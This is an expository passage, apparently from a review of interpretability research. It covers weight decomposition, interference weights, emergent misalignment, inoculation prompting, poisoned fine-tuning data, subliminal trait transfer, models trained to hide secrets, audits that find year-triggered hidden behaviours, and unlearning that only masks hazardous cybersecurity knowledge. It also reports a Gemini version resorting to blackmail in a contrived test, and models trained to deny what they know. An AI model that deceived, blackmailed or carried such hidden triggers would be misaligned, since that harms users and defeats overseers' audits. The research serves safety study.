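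VPD withstands only limited attacks. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. Requiring complete robustness would not necessarily produce a better decomposition, because an adversary can also combine many small, normally harmless effects of unused weights. It remains unclear how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

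### Larger models and editing by component

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single matrices from three other models. A judge saw four examples on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring low importances did not raise the scores on the two larger models much above chance.

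The paper's method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It trains a sparse code to rebuild the activations and uses the same code to switch the weight components on and off. It also learns from the output of the matrix under study, whereas VPD learns partly from changes in the model's final output. This makes training easier in deep models, but it gives up some of what distinguished parameter decomposition from SAEs. The method doesn't require the components to add up to the weights or to survive arbitrary removals, and it depends on activations, as an SAE does. The VPD scores come from runs done for this same paper, which proposes a competing method, so better tuning might raise them.

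They also edited weights by removing the components with the strongest estimated effect on a feature found by a separately trained SAE. They then divided the change in that feature by the change in other features. In Qwen-3-8B this ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random components, but it was still only 0.053, so by this measure the edit changed other features much more than its target. VPD's components did slightly worse than random ones.

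Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in their small model that are active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and changed the output of one so that the model would predict a surprised face. The edit worked and left the model's predictions on most other text unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples achieved a better balance between the intended change and side effects. They also chose this task because it seemed to have its own subcomponents. Even so, this is a stronger test than a successful fact edit, because they described the subcomponent first and used that description to predict what changing it would do.

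### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even if a network were completely decomposed into readable parts, it would still be unclear what the connections between the parts mean. A part that writes to the residual stream affects every later part that reads along an overlapping direction. The strength of this direct connection, called a virtual weight, is the inner product of the writing and reading directions.

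In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied these connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and calculated the about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

In the main example, the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has reached "IN". It correctly predicts "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

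Suppose, for example, that "instit" writes (1, 0) and "IN" writes (0.8, 0.6), while the output "utions" reads along (3, 0) and "E" along (0, 2). The weight from "instit" to "utions" is 3, as it should be, because they form "institutions". The weight from "IN" to "E" is 1.2. But the weight from "IN" to "utions" is 2.4, twice as large, only because "IN" and "instit" point in similar directions. With so few tokens, training could easily find directions that avoid this. The real model has 4,096 tokens and therefore 16.8 million direct weights between them. Only 2.1 million numbers determine all of these weights, so training cannot set each one separately.

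Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight in two ways. **Effectiveness** estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight *w* that leads directly to an output, it is

½*w*² × the average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*),

where *s* is the activation of the source and *p* is the predicted probability of the output. If "utions" has a probability of 0.00001 after "IN" in the invented example, its weight contributes about 0.00003 each time "IN" occurs. If "E" has a probability of 0.1, its weight contributes about 0.065, or more than 2,000 times as much, despite being half the size. Other paths through the network already make "utions" so unlikely that an extra push hardly matters.

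**Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. A harmful weight has a negative score, because the model predicts better without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" can only take probability away from the right answer, because "utions" never follows "IN". In the real model this weight was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

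Large weights were sometimes helpful. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to Chinese punctuation and to the first bytes of Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic script. A third feature was active on line breaks in code, and its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. These weights were almost uninformative because another path through attention nearly cancelled them. The most useful direct weights were negative and kept the feature inactive on other kinds of blank space.

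Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective did almost nothing. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

Many small weights still seem to matter a little. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, although some of these scores were too close to zero to distinguish from noise. The most helpful 2.4% of weights accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% for 99%. The remaining 1% of the helpfulness was spread over about a third of all the weights, or more than 100 million connections. The top 2.4% would be about 8 million connections, more than twice the number of parameters in the original model.

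This long tail could come from the choice of parts. A computation that takes thousands of weights between individual tokens might take only a few between parts of speech or languages. Turner and colleagues suspect that better parts would help more than better scoring of the weights. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic, but the "utions" example does not depend on the transcoder, since the weight runs directly from one token to another.

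Like the average loss, both scores can miss a weight that determines the output on one token in a billion. "Interference" here means no useful effect on the data the researchers tested. The connection from "IN" to "utions" remains in the network and could still change the output on an unusual input where the other paths did not suppress it.

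## Structure that ordinary prompts do not show

When a regularity that a network has learned does not affect its output on ordinary text, researchers can change the model or the prompt until it does. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a behaviour that appears afterwards may have been latent in the network, or the experiment may have created it. Often both seem partly true, with fine-tuning adding a link to something the network already had.

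### Rules inferred from scattered facts

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned language models on documents that each held a small piece of evidence about a hidden fact. In one task, the hidden fact was the identity of a city, such as Paris, that appeared only under a label like "City 50337". Each document gave its distance or direction from a known city. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not identify it from a nearby city. The team also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised.

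One distance from a known place narrows the city's location to a circle on the globe. A second distance gives another circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third usually determines which point is correct. The training set therefore contains more than enough information to identify the city, although no document names it.

The team trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Training had included no questions of either kind. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning essentially failed on this task, so the models probably inferred the city during training rather than while answering.

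Another task shows that models can learn from documents that each contain very little evidence. Treutlein and colleagues trained some models on flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and others on flips of an 80% coin. A single flip provides only about 0.04 bits of evidence for telling these coins apart, and they calculated that 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. From the probabilities the models gave to the two answers, the team correctly identified which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. Many small changes to the weights must have added up to affect an answer in words, much as in the 1986 account of distributed memory.

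In the city task, the model already contained facts about Paris's location, country and food. Fine-tuning linked the label to that knowledge. The link could be a single direction that makes the label resemble "Paris", or many separate adjustments, and we can't tell which from the model's answers alone. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and had no access to its weights.

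Models may be able to identify a function when the training documents do not name it. In a harder task, each document showed the results of one of two arithmetic functions without naming either. The fine-tuned models identified the right pair more often than the baseline, though still poorly. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related finding, that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display and describe it when asked. A model's output can therefore include a word for structure learned in training before any researcher has found a direction or neuron for it.

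### Narrow training with broad effects

In the city task, training on one fact changed the answers to closely related questions. Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader effect in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. When asked a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did.

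Training on the same kind of flawed code did not produce the broad effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone does not explain the effect. This suggests that the model learned something about the sort of character who would give insecure code to a user who had not asked for it.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside the model later that year. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations and measured which latents became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Several seemed to represent kinds of persona. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering the original model toward this latent produced misaligned answers, and steering a misaligned model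 away from it reduced them.

The latent came from the original model, so fine-tuning probably amplified a representation that was already there. This would also explain why a narrow dataset changes behaviour so widely. Increasing one existing tendency lowers the loss on every harmful example, whereas to learn a rule that applies only to code, the model must also learn to distinguish code from other inputs. One direction with a short description controls much of the broad change in behaviour, which is some evidence that such structure can be named. But several latents were involved, and the steering results do not show that "toxic persona" describes every input on which this one is active.

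### Behaviour that returns under particular prompts

Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave normally again, but a model that behaves normally on standard questions may still have the tendency to misbehave.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied this for inoculation prompting, a method meant to prevent emergent misalignment. The method adds an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour to every harmful training example, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The aim is for the model to learn to misbehave under the instruction and not in general. The team used "You are a malicious, evil assistant." as the instruction and trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice.

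Without a system prompt (text placed before the conversation), the smaller models gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to 48.1%. Instructions to give risky advice or unusual tips also raised it. Earlier work had found that "You write secure code" brought back the misalignment, even though it is an instruction to behave well and hardly resembles the training instruction.

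Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would have this effect. They recorded the model's activations just before it began its reply and compared them with the average for the inoculated training examples. They also used a standard measure to compare each prompt's meaning with that of the training instruction. Their second case was an instruction to write everything in capital letters. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

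| Behaviour | Model size | Similar activations | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A list of suspicious phrases would therefore be a poor predictor of when the capital letters return. The activations predict the return better, but they may not explain it. Activations just before a reply already reflect much of what the reply will be, so two prompts that lead to the same behaviour would tend to produce similar activations whatever the cause. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as correlational. One could test for a cause by moving the activations towards the training average under a harmless prompt and checking whether the behaviour appears.

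In one experiment, fine-tuning linked an instruction to misaligned behaviour, although the harmful examples had little effect by themselves. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tests, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The rate of misaligned answers under that instruction stayed near the untrained model's 7%. When they added clean examples with a normal prompt until only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the instruction rose to 16%, while the rate under the normal prompt did not change.

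They explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the strength of the trait is 3*a* + *b* when both the task and the instruction are present, where *a* is the weight on the task and *b* is the weight on the instruction. The task counts three times as much because it is the more prominent feature. Training on poisoned data alone requires 3*a* + *b* = 1, and a penalty on large weights then gives *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. On a different task, the instruction contributes only 0.1. Adding clean examples, which have the task but neither the instruction nor the trait, also requires 3*a* = 0. The solution becomes *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the instruction produces the full trait on any task.

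The poisoned data is ambiguous in the same way as the earlier example in which every French text was about cooking, and the clean examples resolve the ambiguity. Neither part of the mixture creates the hidden behaviour alone, which is a problem for anyone who inspects training data piece by piece.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In another experiment, a model passed on a trait through training data in which a reader could see no trace of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who named this subliminal learning in 2025, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

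The trait generally did not pass to students built on a different base model, and showing the lists to a model in its prompt did not transfer it either. This suggests that the lists did not contain a message that meant "owl", because any sufficiently capable model should have been able to learn such a message.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small list of changes, Δ. For an unrelated input, let *g* be the list of slopes that give how much the output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original output by about *g*·Δ. A student that starts from the same weights and trains to match the teacher moves in proportion to

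(*g*·Δ) *g*.

The dot product of this step with Δ is (*g*·Δ)², which can't be negative. So on any input, a small enough step moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to Δ.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the effect. Its output is *a* on questions about animals and *a* + *b* on number lists. The teacher and the student both start with each weight at 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its *a* to 1.1, so its output on number lists rises from 2 to 2.1. The student then trains only on the number 2.1. Its output on number lists depends equally on both weights, so each rises by 0.05. Its output on animal questions therefore also rises by 0.05, half the teacher's increase, although the number 2.1 has no connection with animals.

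Now suppose another student computes its output on number lists as *b* − *a*, starting from *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so it also outputs 2 at first. Training it to output 2.1 raises *b* to 3.05 and lowers *a* to 0.95, which moves the student away from the trait. The effect of training on the same number therefore depends on how the student's weights are connected.

This is why subliminal learning suggests that a trait is encoded across many weights. Each list of numbers reflects a slight shift in the teacher's output, and only a network with nearly the same slopes turns these shifts back into the right weight changes. However, the theorem covers a single small step, while the experiments took many, and it would hold equally well if Δ were concentrated in a few weights. The experiments are better evidence that the lists carry no message that networks in general can decode than of how widely the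 model stores the trait.

Something similar may happen in ordinary development, where companies often train new models on the replies of older ones. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from such data worked surprisingly poorly at Google DeepMind. They examined a version of the company's Gemini model that confused dates and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Replacing the replies to some small sets of prompts with replies from a different teacher model removed both behaviours, but dropping the same prompts did not.

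If the behaviours came only from those examples, dropping them should have worked. The rest of the data must have carried enough of the influence, and the other teacher's replies probably counteracted it. Engels and Nanda consider seven explanations, including subliminal learning and the more ordinary possibility that the filters missed very mild instances of the behaviour.

### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

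In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a transferred trait can be read inside the student, though the owl experiment might suggest otherwise. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the difference over the texts at each of the first five tokens.

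Averaging can reveal structure that is weakly active but always present. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations by a constant 0.05 along some direction, and that the rest of the change along that direction varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to detect on any single text. Over 10,000 independent texts, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01, so the shift is five times as large as the noise.

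The team converted the average difference in activations into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", and steering produced text that resembled the training documents. Another model had acquired a love of cats from training on number lists. The ten words that its average difference promoted most included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At least in this model, the change in activations was readable even though the number lists contained no readable message. Training could therefore have made small changes to many weights and still produced a shift in activations that is easy to name.

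An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models. It did over 30 times better on specific details. The tests covered 33 models built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

However, the traces may be a product of how researchers build such models. If every training document is about baking, the network can reduce its loss by always shifting its activations towards baking, because the data includes no other topics on which the shift would raise the loss. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which suggests this kind of overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended content less well.

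Many of the experiments in this section use models with one narrow behaviour, because researchers then know what they are looking for. Ordinary training mixes thousands of topics, so it is unlikely to shift everything in the network in one direction. A method that easily finds what the cake-baking model was trained for could fail on a tendency that developed gradually over a long and varied training run.

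### Models trained to hold a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried to avoid such traces by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations when they trained two of their three kinds of model. They wanted to study information that a model uses but does not state. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word is not in its training data, so the model must infer it from the hints, as Treutlein's models inferred the city.

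Another model gives advice that assumes the user is female. For example, it answers a question about health guidelines with the guidelines for women. If the user asks about their gender directly, the model replies that it has no information about it. It learned the assumption from only 500 examples in which gender affected the right answer, and other examples trained it to deny having this information.

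The team first checked that the models used their secrets. On tasks that required the secrets, the fine-tuned models scored about as well as the original models given the secret in the prompt. The team then gave a smaller model, the auditor, evidence from different extraction techniques and had it guess the secrets. Techniques that used only the model's input and output text were the most successful in every setting. Techniques that examined activations also helped consistently, but less.

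Fine-tuning created these secrets, although the models already had concepts such as "female" and "gold". The results show that a model can answer a direct question about information it has learned incorrectly, and that its other behaviour can reveal the error. They don't show where the secret is represented, since an output containing "gold" could depend on one direction or many. Reading the secret from activations also doesn't show that the model used it at that point.

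A hidden behaviour can be harder to find if it affects no output in the test. The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons included such a case in a larger audit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that the audit covered 68 small sets of added weights, each of which modifies a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. One modified model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027.

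An AI auditor examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools:

| Available to the auditor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Also steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Also readings of individual neurons | 75% |

The auditor used the neuron readings to identify the Israeli-food behaviour in all three attempts, although the behaviour never appeared. An auditor can therefore use evidence from inside the model to find a rarely active structure whose trigger no one has guessed.

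The method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. If so, labels for the original neurons remain useful after fine-tuning. Their conclusion agrees with the persona result, in which fine-tuning seemed to amplify something the original model already represented. But the method requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. Narrow training may also have left the conspicuous changes that Minder and colleagues warned about, so the 75% figure may not carry over to models with broader training.

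### Unlearning that hides knowledge

The reverse experiment starts with knowledge that a model certainly has and tries to remove it. Developers use unlearning methods to remove dangerous or private information, and usually judge these methods by whether the model still answers questions about it. If the knowledge comes back too easily, the training must have hidden it rather than removed it.

Changing the prompt can reveal information that standard tests miss. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which a model appeared to have forgotten particular information when given standard tests, but not when given different questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of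 tests. Prompts do not change the weights, so the model must still have held any recovered information that the prompts did not supply.

Recovery through further training is harder to interpret because the model may learn the facts again. To rule this out, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in 2024 trained unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on others that do not follow from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网. The new training could not have taught those facts, so they must have remained in the weights.

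The forum post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives a plausible explanation for why further training can easily restore a suppressed behaviour. Suppression can leave the structure that supports the behaviour in place. Further training then only has to reconnect that structure to the output, which is much easier than rebuilding it.

Another forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, gives reason to be cautious about such scores. Fine-tuning on unrelated school mathematics problems increased accuracy on hazardous questions for five of six unlearning methods. For one of the five, general ability also rose, which could account for the gain. When the author read the recovered answers, only 40% to 47% seemed genuine. The rest contradicted themselves or were degenerate text. A model that picks the right option out of four may be guessing or have recovered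 only a vague association.

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 unlearned models using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some scored close to 25%, the same as guessing, when they had to choose a letter. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

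The two tests can disagree because unlearning may make all the answers unlikely without changing their ranking. Suppose the right answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.0004 and each wrong answer's falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. The model will almost never produce the right answer, but that answer is still four times as likely as each wrong one.

In the paper's account, unlearning methods work in two main ways. Some produce models that behave as if they had a hidden trigger. Text about cybersecurity activates something that disrupts the rest of the computation, and the methods that look most successful on the standard test seem to work this way. Other methods let the model compute the answer and then suppress it in the last layers. They do this by amplifying neurons that are active on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, or in one case by a factor of hundreds.

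In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought suppressed answers back to first place. Removing even one fact properly seems to take more neurons. For 15 of 18 facts in the first part of the study, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to change the model's answer. The few dozen neurons therefore probably act as a switch for a whole field of knowledge, while the facts themselves remain spread over many others.

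Restoring neurons has the same weakness as restoring vectors in causal tracing, since the restored values could carry information from the original model. Removing something from the unlearned model avoids this problem. In models trained with the methods K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity moved the activations in a common direction. Before the researchers removed this direction, the right answer ranked first only 32% to 47% of the time, so by the ranking test alone these models seemed to have lost much of the knowledge. Afterward, it ranked first 72% to 84% of the time. The direction was the same for every question, so it could not have contained the answers. An unlearned model's low score, even on the stricter test, may therefore reflect a block that no one has found yet.

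## Attempts to give a distributed structure one name

Shone and Dunlap could remove the direction that suppressed cybersecurity answers without knowing what else it did. To predict its other effects or recognise it in another model, researchers need to work out what it stands for. A good name applies exactly when the structure is present and lets researchers predict what changing the structure will do. As names, researchers have tried written descriptions, directions, invented words, the words that an activation makes a model likely to produce and, more recently, whole paragraphs.

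### Descriptions written from top examples

A neuron, direction or SAE latent is usually labeled from its top examples, the passages on which it is most active. A model then scores the label by using it to predict activity on new passages.

The research group EleutherAI worked on a stricter test for whole SAEs, similar to Goodfire's simulation test for neurons. If the descriptions of all the latents were complete, a language model using them could replace the encoder with almost no change in the network's behaviour.

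In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a neuron's top examples, the texts that activate it most strongly, can be misleading. In BERT, an early transformer, a neuron's top examples from one collection of text often had an obvious theme, but those from another collection could have a different and equally obvious one. Random directions in BERT's activation space could produce the same effect. The team attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

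A simple calculation reproduces both effects if texts on the same topic have similar activations. Suppose a collection covers 1,000 topics and we measure every text along a random direction. If the topics' average readings follow a bell curve, the highest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the next about 2.9. If texts on one topic differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations, nearly all of the top ten examples will come from the highest topic, which might be sailing. In a collection with no texts about sailing, they will come from the next topic, which might be wedding speeches. Either label would look certain even though the direction was random.

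As with the Titanic neuron, the label "sailing" would fit only the strongest activations. A test of the label therefore has to include passages from the whole range of activations and from more than one collection.

Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many regions that some appeared to respond by chance.

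The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT model that has random weights. Using 300 film-review sentences, it tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Testing 120 directions would produce about six such results by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes them.

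A simple probe on the random network also predicts sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because the activations still depend on the input words, as they did in the randomised models on which Heap and colleagues trained SAEs, and words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews. "Negative review" may therefore be a fair label for what the probe's direction tracks in the text, even though the network never learned anything about reviews.

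*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends counting only what a trained network shows beyond such a control. For probes, this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. The control can also be more specific, such as a network with one randomised block or a checkpoint from partway through training.

Even if a label passes a good control, several incompatible explanations may still fit the same network. Interventions can also make a correct label seem wrong, because removing a part changes little if other parts compensate for its loss.

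### Directions that change meaning with strength

Researchers can use a direction without describing it, by measuring along it or steering a model with it. Many work with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. In a July 2024 note, Olah set out two parts of the hypothesis: adding two directions combines their features, and a direction's length shows the feature's intensity or the model's confidence that it is present. For example, the Monday direction should be shorter when it is unclear whether a text refers to Monday.

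If both claims were always true, a direction would be close to an ideal name, and a weak activation would mean less of the same thing. Linear probes and steering often work well, which is evidence for the hypothesis. But almost any smooth response looks linear over a small enough range, so successful steering at one strength doesn't show what happens at other strengths.

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested both claims by training steering vectors. Gradient descent adjusted each vector until adding it to a language model's activations made the model perform a chosen task, such as writing with negative sentiment. One vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each worked for their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third.

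The result with four strengths may seem to require a very complicated response, but a simple mechanism could produce it. Suppose a model performs whichever task has the highest score, and each score is a straight-line function of the steering strength *s*:

| Strength | Task A: *s* | Task B: 2*s* − 2 | Task C: 3*s* − 5 | Task D: 4*s* − 9 | Task performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −5 | A |
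| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | B |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | C |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | D |

Each of the four tasks in this invented model has its own direction, and the steering vector is a mixture of all four. The only nonlinear step is choosing the highest score.

Superposition offers a similarly simple explanation for the sum. If a layer stores three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), adding the first two directions gives (1, 1), which points along the third. Hewitt's results could therefore arise in a network that stores every task along a direction. They could also come from a less orderly structure, and measuring each task's score at many steering strengths would help distinguish these possibilities. In either case, a successful steering experiment doesn't show that its vector is the name of the task.

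Gradient descent could adjust thousands of numbers to find vectors with these effects, so the vectors may not correspond to anything the model normally uses. Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to call alternatives such as averages of activations more natural, since those averages are also odd objects in a high-dimensional space and steer less well than trained vectors. Hewitt accepts that a good definition of "natural" may exist and asks those who rely on one to state it. One candidate is that a vector is natural if ordinary text sometimes moves the activations along it at the strengths in question. Hewitt also allows that some directions may be truly linear, but objects to relying on linearity for features in general.

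This matters most for weak activations. In the invented model, a researcher who labelled the vector from its strongest effects would call it D. At strength 1, the researcher would then expect a little of D or dismiss the activation as noise, and either way would miss task A. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* similarly reports that different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes in ordinary neurons. Hewitt's experiments show that whole models can respond in this way, but not how often the models' own activations produce such responses. Until someone measures that, a label based on strong activations is a guess about the weak ones.

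### Inventing a word

Hewitt had earlier argued, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), that people and models need new words for concepts they do not share. The position paper introduced a method called neologism learning:

1. Researchers add a new token to a model's vocabulary, with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network.
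2. They use the token in ordinary prompts, such as a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with a reply that shows the concept.
3. They train the embedding to make such replies more likely, and keep everything else in the model fixed.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word. The embedding is one vector, but the model can respond to it with any computation it can already perform, spread over any number of neurons, so a new word could control a distributed structure whose parts no one has located yet.

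Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They measured how much each word closed the gap between the model's ordinary replies and the training examples. For example, ordinary replies averaged 787 words and the short training examples averaged 90, so a word that closed 105% of the gap would produce replies of about 55 words.

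They also asked the model what the new words meant, although no training example had explained them. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model's description included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test these descriptions, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description or a synonym it had given, and measured the effect on its replies.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
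|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, but they are not purely Gemma's own. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote them after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions. For the word that increased the use of "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based its description on how often Gemma used "like" in those answers, rather than on an explanation in them.

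A description can also have the right effect without matching what the trained word does. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random string of characters. A judge would score such a reply as wrong whether or not the trained word ever produces one, so the 127% does not show that the description is accurate.

Single existing words did much worse. The most common synonym closed only 25% of the gap on average. Many synonyms also resembled the word from which Hewitt and colleagues had initialized the embedding. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". These synonyms may reflect the starting word rather than what the embedding learned in training.

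A few synonyms worked even though people would not recognise them as synonyms. For an early version of the one-sentence word, Gemma gave "lack", which Hewitt and colleagues call a machine-only synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini-2.5-Flash the median fell from 37 to 4. Asking for "a record answer" did not shorten replies, so the effect does not come from every odd adjective, though some others might shorten replies somewhat.

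Neologism learning is most interesting for concepts that have no ordinary word. Hewitt and colleagues trained one token to stand for replies more probable than a reference reply under a stronger Gemini model. They trained it together with words for short replies and for replies with many numbers. The new word produced the intended kind of reply 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. It also worked in combination with the other words, although requests for all three properties at once succeeded less often. For short replies alone, five examples worked better than the word trained for them.

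Tests show that these words can control the model, but nobody has tested whether they apply when, and only when, the structure is present. The model can read the new tokens but cannot produce them, so it cannot use them to label a text. Like Hewitt's steering vectors, the embeddings come from an optimisation that can reach unusual parts of the space, and some grew much longer than ordinary embeddings. Penalising length kept them close to normal size and tended to improve results somewhat when training used several kinds of prompt.

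### Reading words from the middle of a model

Neologism learning trains a vector for a chosen concept. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) instead calculates a vector for every word in the model's vocabulary. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A small change to the residual stream in a middle layer affects the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to obtain one matrix *J* for each layer. If *h* is an activation vector and *U* is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for words, the lens ranks words by the entries of

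*U* × norm(*Jh*),

where "norm" rescales the vector as the model itself would. Each row of *UJ* is the J-lens vector of one token.

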